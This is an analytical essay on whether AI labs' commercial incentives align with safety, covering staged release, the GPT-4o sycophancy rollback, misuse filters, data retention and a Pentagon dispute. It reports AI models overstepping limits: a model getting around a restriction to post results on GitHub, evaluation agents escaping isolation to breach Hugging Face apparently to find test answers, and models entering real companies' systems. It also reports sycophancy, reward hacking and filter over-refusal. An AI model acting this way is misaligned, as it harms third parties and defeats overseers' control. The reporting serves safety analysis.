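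In 2025, OpenAI partly agreed with them. It described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a period when it expected AGI to arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research and a co-author of the 2019 announcement, objected publicly. As Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Brundage said that the GPT-2 release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said that none of the caution had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He objected most to the burden of proof he saw in the new account, under which a company keeps releasing models unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

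The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of the history. OpenAI justified its decision by the ways people might misuse a text generator, and none of its reasons depends on how suddenly AGI arrives. It is less clear whether he is right about the burden of proof, because the 2025 text also commits OpenAI to acting before risks fully materialise. OpenAI also seems to have changed the disputed passage. In his reply, *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI as writing that it "didn't release" GPT-2, but the company's page now reads "initially didn't release".

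GPT-2 also called for more caution than a chatbot because OpenAI was going to publish the model's weights (its parameter values), and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Mowshowitz points out that the critics wanted the full model published at once, before anyone knew what it would do. It turned out to do very little, but the staged release let OpenAI find that out while it could still stop. In 2022, Stability AI also planned a staged release, offering its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

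GPT-2 is weak evidence that staged release prevents harm, since there turned out to be little harm to prevent. But OpenAI did take the method seriously. It released four sizes of the model over nine months while outside researchers studied them, and it said it was willing to change course. However, OpenAI chose those researchers itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors don't have to fear losing access if they publish unflattering findings.

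### Scott Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander replied to the 2023 text in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He mainly argued that OpenAI's reasoning supports a much slower policy than the one it followed. A company that really wanted society to adapt would release one model, then wait until society had adapted and alignment researchers had learned everything they could from it before releasing another. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought nobody believed that society had even partially adapted to any of these. He considered OpenAI gradualist only in the sense that it wasn't building everything in secret and releasing it all at once.

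Meanwhile, he argued, harmless chatbots "burn timeline" by drawing money and talent into the field, so dangerous systems arrive sooner and alignment researchers have less time to prepare. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031, which would cut the time available from twenty years to eight. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, but his argument depends only on the date having moved earlier, not on how far it moved.

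He then did OpenAI the favour of constructing three better arguments for speed:

- A careful lab can give up its lead only once. It should do so late, when researchers can study models that are actually dangerous, and until then it has to keep its lead.
- If labs discover the efficient algorithms now, later progress will depend on building bigger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. If they leave those algorithms undiscovered, an AI might find them and improve very suddenly.
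- A small but frightening accident might persuade governments and labs to cooperate, and it would be better to have that accident five years before the real danger than five months before.

Alexander doubted all of them. Rivals had matched each of OpenAI's supposed leads within months. The alignment researchers he knew were already fully occupied with existing models. And the plan would work only if the companies now racing each other behaved responsibly later, when their products would be worth even more.

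His objection about pace seems right to me. The benefits of learning are a reason to release a model that already exists, but they have no bearing on how soon to train the next one. OpenAI could have made every model public and waited longer between them. It might reply that its rivals would not have waited, which may be true, but that argument rests on competition rather than the value of learning. The pace had certainly increased since GPT-2. OpenAI took nine months to release that one model in 2019, but it released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

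Releases also directly affect the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz thinks ChatGPT's main effects were a huge increase in spending on AI, more capital and attention for OpenAI, and OpenAI's transformation into a product company. These effects shorten the time available for learning about safety without adding to what developers know about it.

### What the method needs

Even at a sensible pace, iterative deployment protects people only under certain conditions:

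- Failures appear while they are still small. A flaw that emerges only in much stronger systems gives no early warning.
- The developer can reverse them. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't withdraw published weights or undo a death.
- Each release is a modest step from the last. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the method works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little.
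- The public model is close to the strongest one in use inside the company. Otherwise the public is testing an old model while the new risks arise indoors.

Mowshowitz, who supports iterative deployment for current models, thinks it can be great only if developers use it in part to figure out when to stop. He also doubts that the steps will stay modest. He thinks GPT-3, GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning models could all count as jumps, and the worst jumps may still be to come. A new capability could make existing safety methods fail while also making that failure much more dangerous.

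Some arithmetic shows how much a good record is worth when these conditions hold. Suppose a model fails in some particular way with an unknown probability *p* on each use, and *n* independent uses have gone by without that failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

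Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3 million uses without the failure, the upper bound on its rate is one in a million. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but a failure-free record alone can't establish that. At one in a million, the next billion uses would produce roughly 1,000 failures.

A widely used model can reach a billion uses quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. If each of them used it only once a week, there would be about 3 million uses an hour and a billion in two weeks.

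This is good news if the failure is a bad recipe, because the company will see the first few cases and fix the problem long before there are 1,000. But even one case is too many if the failure is giving someone decisive help with a mass-casualty attack. Suppose the company wanted the same 95% confidence that the expected number of such cases in the next billion uses was at most 0.01. It would first need 300 billion uses without a single case, which is 300 times the number of uses it was trying to justify.

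These figures assume that the developer notices every failure. If it notices only one in ten, the upper bound is ten times higher. The calculation also assumes that future uses will resemble past ones, but attackers change their methods, and each new model differs from the one whose record was measured. A developer can carry over some of its confidence to a new model, and the smaller the change between models, the more it can carry over.

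Step-by-step release can therefore be very effective at finding and reducing common, recoverable failures. For a failure that would be irreversible the first time it happened, developers need other evidence, such as the results of deliberately trying to provoke it before release.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

The method worked, though somewhat late, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

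OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good, and people in a small user trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks included no test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

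The cause of the sycophancy suggests that pleasing customers can conflict with making AI safe. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in the trial then liked the resulting model. So user approval probably helped cause the problem and then helped the model pass the review.

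The episode also supports OpenAI's case. The failure appeared quickly and OpenAI could reverse it. The company learned how many people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which would have been hard to discover without letting people use it. OpenAI said such use had been much less common a year earlier. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements looked good.

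But OpenAI already had some of the information it needed. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance. That work had not reached the people deciding on launches, or at least not as a test that could stop one. The update was also supposed to be small. OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Such combined effects make it hard to know in advance whether a step is small.

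### Harm before release

By 2026, the models that most needed monitoring were often ones the public had never used. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes how the company applied iterative deployment internally by giving staff limited, monitored access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes went past limits OpenAI had set. In one case, OpenAI told it to share its results only on the company's internal Slack, but it got around a restriction and posted them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

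OpenAI's tests had missed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and it added a monitor that tracks the whole task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

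This version of the loop is sensible and exposes far fewer people, but OpenAI still couldn't fully reverse the leak. It quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. No harm came of it because the leaked information was only a better recipe for training a small language model. If the information had been more dangerous, closing the submission would have done little to limit the harm.

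The next day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. They got out and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI had left its deployment safeguards off, including the ones it had described the day before, to measure the models' full capabilities.

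OpenAI published a technical report in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the prototype was the main driver of the intrusion. The agents (models acting on their own through software tools) ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems.

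There were warning signs before the incident. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI traced the underlying behaviour to May, more than two months earlier. The company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. An internal team had seen agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Training may have made the problem worse, since Axios reports that it sometimes rewarded models for completing tasks by unintended means.

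In this case, the early failures did appear while they were small, and people at OpenAI saw some of them but didn't correct them in time. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The account of what the company missed in May and June is therefore mostly its own, and outsiders can't check it very well.

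Anthropic began reviewing its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' real systems. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype. The earliest incident dated from April, Mexico Business News reported, and the company suspended all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions, according to the headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan and The Associated Press, 2026). Axios reports that Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

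Anthropic's cases differed from OpenAI's in that, by Anthropic's account, the test was misconfigured and the models mistakenly assumed that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. That makes the behaviour somewhat less alarming, though each model reacted differently once it had evidence that the targets were real, and Anthropic later walked back its letter to Congress about the misconfiguration.

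Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If they had been scattered at random, a check of 10,000 runs would have missed all three about four times in five. Nobody at Anthropic found the first incident for roughly three months, and the company's record looked clean during that time only because it hadn't been searched.

These incidents are a serious problem for the claim that public release keeps failures small. Ordinary ChatGPT use could not have revealed what an unreleased prototype would do with its safeguards off, and the victims were not users. Labs also learn little from public release about the models they use in-house to build successors.

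On the other hand, events supported Alexander's third argument for speed, about a small but frightening accident, more than he expected. The Hugging Face breach was frightening but contained, it led Anthropic to find breaches of its own within days, and pauses at both companies followed. But the accident happened during internal testing, so labs could have learned the same lesson without selling anything, if they were building models this capable.

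### Release practice at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's practice comes partly from GPT-2. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the model and later co-founded Anthropic. Both companies' safety frameworks make release depend on test results and safeguards, so the companies differ in emphasis. OpenAI has argued more strongly that public use itself improves safety, while Anthropic has been readier to give up some of the evidence from public use to gain time, as it did with the first Claude and, for several months in 2026, with Claude Mythos.

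Keeping a model in-house also has risks. The earliest of Anthropic's testing breaches, in which its tests reached other people's systems, took place while it was holding Mythos back from general release.

Google and DeepMind were more reluctant than OpenAI or Anthropic to release general chatbots to the public. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 and offered only a limited public demonstration, in August 2022. DeepMind described its own chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022 but did not release it, although it did make AlphaFold available to the public. Holding back the chatbots avoided public failures, but it also let OpenAI gather the first large body of evidence about how ordinary people use a chatbot.

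After ChatGPT's release, Google came much closer to OpenAI's approach. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an "experimental" model. A Google product manager told TechCrunch that experimental releases were meant to get feedback and improve a model before its full launch. This is effectively iterative deployment, but Google published the model card, a short document on the model's capabilities and safety tests, about three weeks after the public got access.

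OpenAI has moved towards Anthropic's approach by first offering GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. Restricted access makes a release easier to reverse, because the developer knows who its users are and can cut them off, but it produces much less evidence about ordinary use. If 1,000 trusted users each made ten requests a day for a month without a failure, those 300,000 uses would put the upper bound on the failure rate at one in 100,000. Their requests could still be more informative than the same number from the general public if the users are security experts trying to make the model fail.

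## Whether customers reward safety

The convergence argument depends on a lab's users, who also provide its income, preferring the safer model. In this account, a bank or a hospital wants a model that follows instructions, protects its data and is hard for an outsider to trick. It compares the companies on these points and buys from the best one. That company earns more, and its rivals improve their own safety to win back the contracts they are losing. Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't require anyone to care about anything except money.

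Anthropic claims most openly that customers reward safety. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, a Fortune profile, Kahn (2025) reports that Amodei saw "synergies" between safety work and products for large firms. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Amodei told him. In the prospectus for its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI was a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". But Wang and Soni, who reviewed the filing for Reuters, report that Anthropic also told investors the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

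Amodei had made a more specific version of the claim in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that need explanations for decisions, and he urged competitors to invest in it too. A lender, for instance, may have to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. This is a promising case for convergence between commercial success and safety, because a method for explaining loan refusals might also help researchers detect hidden goals in a model.

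OpenAI has also presented safety as something businesses can buy. In August 2026 it announced a monitoring technique that it said would let it serve its most advanced models safely without keeping business customers' data. Hassabis is closer to the opposite view. He describes a prisoners' dilemma in which a lab gains by skipping slow safety work. A lab can gain this way only if customers don't notice the missing work or don't much mind.

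Amodei's claim is mainly about business customers. He told Kahn that consumer companies tend to make money from attention through advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. OpenAI's sycophantic update illustrates the danger, since people in the trial seemed to like the version that flattered them.

### Two predictions

The claim that the market rewards safety contains two predictions, with very different evidence for each. The first is that buyers will pay for safety of some kind, such as fewer errors, leaks and embarrassing answers. The second is that they will pay for measures that reduce catastrophic risk.

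Whether customers reward safety depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. If a company's chatbot invents a refund policy, the company pays for the mistake. If somebody uses an AI model to help make a pathogen, nearly all the victims are strangers to both the buyer and the seller. Tsoy's market model covers only accidents that cost the buyer money.

Some measures serve both commercial and safety purposes. A model that resists manipulation is less likely to reveal a bank's secrets or help a terrorist, but the bank will pay only for as much resistance as it needs for its own business.

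### What business buyers pay for

There is some direct evidence that businesses pay for everyday safety. Nick Johnston, who leads strategic technology partnerships at Salesforce, told Kahn that the company's customers, especially those in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. Kahn adds that independent public safety benchmarks support their impression. So these buyers noticed a real difference in safety and wanted to act on it, as the mechanism requires.

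Other testimony is harder to interpret. Kate Jensen, previously Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, said that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work. Her test was "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" That is a fair test of reliability, but a model could pass it through capability alone. Kahn concluded that Claude was winning business customers largely because it outperformed its rivals at tasks those customers cared about, particularly coding. Figma, a design software company, chose it for its code, and Microsoft chose it for spreadsheets and presentations.

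Survey evidence on whether customers reward safety is thin. In 2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures released survey data putting Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at about 20%. Menlo is an Anthropic investor, and OpenAI disputes the numbers. Even if they are right, market shares don't show why customers chose one company over another.

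Revenue is also weak evidence that customers reward safety. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the number of customers bringing Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. But customers get capability and safety in the same product, so revenue doesn't show whether a firm came for coding or for security. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its usage and therefore its revenue, which suggests that capability explains much of the growth.

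*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), from a German stock-market site, puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, so growth fell from about 147% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Mowshowitz connects the slowdown with Claude models that people disliked, an impressive new model from OpenAI and Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data. Anthropic also disclosed in the third quarter that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these affected growth.

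A better test would change a safety measure, keep the model the same and see how customers react. Two of Anthropic's decisions in 2026 came fairly close to this.

### The biological filters

Anthropic uses separate AI models, called classifiers, to screen users' requests and Claude's answers, partly to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. In his October reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei wrote that despite months of work on the classifiers, catching nearly all dangerous requests meant blocking a significant number of harmless ones. Biologists joked about how restrictive the classifiers were, and competitors sometimes used their own models' permissiveness as a selling point against Anthropic.

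Some arithmetic shows why this is so hard to avoid. Suppose that one request in a million is dangerous, and that a filter catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will block

999,999 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

harmless requests, and it will stop 0.99 dangerous ones on average. So it blocks about 5,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one it stops. Better detection hardly helps, because even a filter that caught every dangerous request would still block 5,000 harmless ones. The problem comes from the rarity of the danger.

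A rival can offer a looser filter. Suppose that it catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks only 0.1% of harmless ones. These are the results for a billion requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous:

| | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 5 million | 1 million |
| Dangerous requests stopped | 990 | 900 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests blocked per dangerous one stopped | about 5,050 | about 1,110 |

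The looser filter annoys customers a fifth as often but misses ten times as many dangerous requests. Customers experience the difference in annoyance every day, but they will probably never learn about the missed requests unless there is a disaster, and even then they may not know which company's model contributed.

The false alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If biology made up 5% of all requests and accounted for every false alarm, the strict filter would block one harmless biology request in ten. That might well make a biologist change suppliers, but it wouldn't affect a customer such as a bank. Anthropic's total loss would be limited because most of its customers don't work in biology, but the loss would be severe in a field that Amodei, a biologist by training, says he cares about a lot.

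Amodei was listing Anthropic's sacrifices, so he had a reason to stress the cost, and he didn't name the competitors or estimate the lost sales. But his account fits the arithmetic, and it goes against the prospectus's claim that the market rewards this sort of work. Some customers preferred no filter to the strict one, and rivals saw a chance to win them over. Anthropic kept the filter anyway and said it would continue to, which counts against the view that it behaves like any other firm in its market.

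### The data-retention rule

Anthropic yielded more in a dispute over customer data. When it launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos model, on 9 June 2026, it required every prompt and answer to be kept for 30 days. Many business customers previously had "zero data retention", under which Anthropic stored nothing after answering.

The rule had a serious safety purpose. A sophisticated attacker can divide a job into requests that look harmless one at a time. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of someone who asks in one conversation about weaknesses in a company's software and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. A filter that checks each request but keeps no record of earlier ones will miss the pattern.

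The day after the launch, CNA's *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft was restricting its staff's use of the model while its lawyers studied the data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the new models because storing proprietary data would break privacy rules.

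In an August risk report, Anthropic wrote that its data-logging rule would be unpopular and would pose real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but that it was essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced an alternative within about a week. OpenAI's system would look for patterns across conversations and send the company only a narrow warning signal. The data would stay on the customer's infrastructure or in encrypted storage for which the customer held the keys.

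The next day, 20 August, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses hold the data themselves, according to *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic confirmed the plan at the start of September. Anthropic says it had designed the new system with more than 100 customers. That must have taken longer than a day, so the work must have begun before OpenAI's announcement, and customers had objected before then too. The announcement may still have affected the timing.

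Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains the new arrangement:

1. The customer can store the 30 days of data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's automated systems search the data for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or stolen login details.
3. Any warning goes to the customer, whose own staff decide what to do. Anthropic's employees don't have to see the data.

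This is a better product, and it keeps much of the safety benefit. Anthropic reported that customers generally understood why it wanted to keep data. But they cared a lot about their own security, and they struggled mainly with letting Anthropic hold the data, because they had to protect legally privileged documents and other people's private information.

The compromise has a drawback. An employer has good reason to act on the warning if a thief has stolen an employee's login, but if the customer itself is misusing the model, the warning may go to the people responsible for the misuse.

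The transition is harder to defend. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor, which suspended for them a safeguard it had called essential only weeks earlier. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that businesses could now keep the data on their own servers. Anthropic's policy page for its most capable models, *Covered Models*, still listed 30-day retention as the default and offered eligible customers the temporary exemption, which by then also covered Fable 5.2. Filters that check requests as they arrive continued to apply to everyone.

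So buyers accepted a measure against catastrophic misuse once it cost them very little, though many had refused an inconvenient version. Anthropic charges nothing for the new system, and customers who store the data themselves pay only their cloud provider's fees. This partly supports the convergence argument, because commercial pressure led two companies to develop monitoring that more customers would accept. But the same pressure also led Anthropic to relax the rule before the replacement was ready, as the market explanation predicts.

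### The dispute with the Pentagon

The US Defense Department, a customer with far more power than Microsoft, signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. The two then clashed over whether the military could use Claude without the company's restrictions. Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei as saying the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand for unrestricted access. He also argued that current AI systems aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

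In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", a term usually applied to foreign adversaries. The label took effect in March. Fortune reported that military contractors would have to certify that they weren't using Claude in their Pentagon work.

Anthropic's rivals made their own agreements with the Pentagon instead of joining its stand. Within a day of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the department's classified networks. Altman said the agreement included principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. The protections he described were similar to the ones Anthropic wanted, but the agreement allowed the military all lawful uses. Google also signed a Pentagon contract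 in 2026, a year after dropping its own ban on weapons uses.

Anthropic sued and described the expected damage to the courts:

- It expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue immediately, according to its head of public sector in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.
- It could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other firms that depend on the department.
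- More than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts about continuing, and a financial company had paused talks on a $50 million contract, its lawyer said in a hearing reported by ArcaMax.
- Its finance chief put the possible harm to 2026 revenue at anywhere from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions.

In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully given Anthropic a label similar to the Pentagon's, but based on another statute. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks that the department thought its contract allowed. The majority had no reason to doubt the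 company's good intentions, but said the label depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The idea that buyers want reliability is therefore ambiguous. By Jensen's test, a reliable model does what the customer asks. A model that refuses some orders on principle fails that test, and the Pentagon treated the refusal as a defect. Most businesses will never ask Claude to run a weapon, so they can both enjoy its obedience and approve of its principles. The two conflict only when a customer wants something that the developer has ruled out.

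In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's claim that the blacklisting had cost it billions in lost business. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court, which had not yet decided, would probably rehear the case.

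Anthropic's total sales more than doubled in the quarter after the label took effect, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. Sales might have grown even faster without the dispute, so the claim of billions in losses could still be true, though Anthropic had a legal interest in a high estimate. The growth shows that a fast-growing company can survive punishment by a very powerful customer, but not that customers rewarded Anthropic for standing firm, since they were also buying better models.

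The case is also imperfect evidence about markets, because the department used legal powers that ordinary customers lack. A contractor that preferred Claude still couldn't use it for Pentagon work, and some of the worried business customers may have feared the government more than they disliked Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic warned investors that government hostility could damage its relations with commercial customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Still, a major buyer penalised Anthropic for a safety limit, and at least one rival promptly took on work for that buyer.

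### The share price on 30 November

Investors seemed to respond more warmly to Anthropic that autumn. On 30 November 2026, 11 days after its shares began trading, the company announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to meet its safety goals. Its shares rose $14.57 that day, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI.

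It would be easy to read too much into this. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* lists three other possible reasons for the rise:

- Funds that track the widely used MSCI share indexes had a reason to buy, because Anthropic joined those indexes at the close of trading that day.
- Some investors speculated that its November revenue had beaten expectations.
- There were reports that it was about to announce research on encryption.

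The shares were also volatile. They had fallen to $73.85 on the previous Wednesday, then rose about 24% to close at $91.88 on the Friday, before the company announced the delay.

Even if the delay caused part of Monday's rise, investors may have liked it for reasons unrelated to safety. They could have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic felt secure in its lead, or hoped that the law Amodei proposed the same day would slow its rivals too. Shareholders can also profit from a delay without using Claude, while customers have to wait longer for the next model.

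## Paying for safety research out of commercial growth

A customer who buys Claude only to write code may still help make AI safer if Anthropic spends enough of the money on the right safety research. This part of the convergence argument can therefore hold even if customers don't care about safety.

Safety researchers need computing power for their experiments, colleagues who could earn a lot elsewhere, and access to the strongest models. Companies pay for these with revenue and with money from investors who expect revenue later. In *The Checklist* (2024), the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman wrote that the company's ability to do safety work depended in large part on its access to frontier technology. He wrote that if Anthropic couldn't find enough computing power, or botched a major pretraining run, it would lose most of its opportunity to contribute. He therefore thought staying close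 to the frontier was perhaps Anthropic's top priority for the time being, subject to safety rules that might be very demanding.

If safety research depends on having a frontier model, a lab can describe nearly all of its capability spending as support for safety. Testing that claim requires looking at how much safety research the lab actually does.

### Growth in total and growth in share

The claim that commercial growth pays for safety research could mean that safety research grows in absolute terms as the company grows, or that it keeps pace with the work that makes models more capable. If a lab grows from 100 units of computing power to 1,000 and cuts the share for safety research from 20% to 6%, safety research triples from 20 units to 60, while everything else grows from 80 units to 940.

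| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safety research | 20 | 60 |
| Capability work | 80 | 940 |
| Capability work per unit of safety research | 4 | about 16 |

Spending on safety research has tripled, but its share of the total has fallen by more than two thirds. The lab's announcement of record safety spending and a critic's complaint that safety is falling behind the lab's other work can therefore both be true.

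Which of these matters depends on what determines the date when AI becomes dangerous. Suppose first that the lab's own work determines it, and that reaching a dangerous level takes *K* units of capability work. If the lab always gives a share *s* to safety, then by the time it gets there it has done

*K* × *s*/(1 − *s*)

units of safety research. The size of the budget has dropped out. A richer lab reaches the dangerous level sooner, but it has done no more safety research by then than a poorer lab with the same share. If *K* is 940, a lab that gives safety 20% will have done 235 units of safety research when it arrives, and a lab that gives 6% will have done 60.

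If rivals will reach the dangerous level on a fixed date whatever this lab does, extra revenue buys more safety research before that date, and the total amount is what matters. So absolute growth in safety research may be enough for a lab that follows others, but a lab that sets the pace needs to maintain safety research's share as it grows. Anthropic could reasonably rely on the weaker prediction in 2023. By October 2026, when Amodei was describing a lead of several months, it needed something closer to the stronger prediction.

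The formula treats all research as interchangeable, so it can be too harsh on a lab or too lenient. Safety research usually needs less computing power than training a huge model, so it doesn't need an equal amount. But some safety research takes time, however much a lab spends. One tester found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. A lab that doubles its budget and halves its schedule may miss similar ones, even if safety's share of the budget stays the same.

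### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over that period.

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fixed amount of computing power, equal to 20% of what the company had secured at the time, although the promise sounded like one for an ongoing share. If OpenAI's supply later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total, even if the team received all of it.

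The team lasted less than a year. It published some research, including experiments in which a model about as strong as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A few days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team, that its computing budget had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors.

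I find this the strongest evidence against the claim that commercial growth pays for safety research. OpenAI was growing very fast during those ten months, so a lack of commercial success can't explain the shortfall. Growth may well have made the shortfall worse, because serving ChatGPT's new customers also required processors.

OpenAI moved the team's remaining members into its other research groups and put John Schulman, a co-founder, in charge of alignment research. Leike joined Anthropic that month, and Schulman followed in August. Spreading safety researchers across a company can help get their methods into products, but it also removes the separate budget that outsiders could have compared with what the company had promised.

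OpenAI's later pledge came through its non-profit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation. When the company restructured in October 2025, the Foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth some $130 billion, and pledged $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", which OpenAI compared to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. The announcement didn't divide the money between the two. In March 2026 the Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, again across several causes, so neither figure shows how much will go to alignment research.

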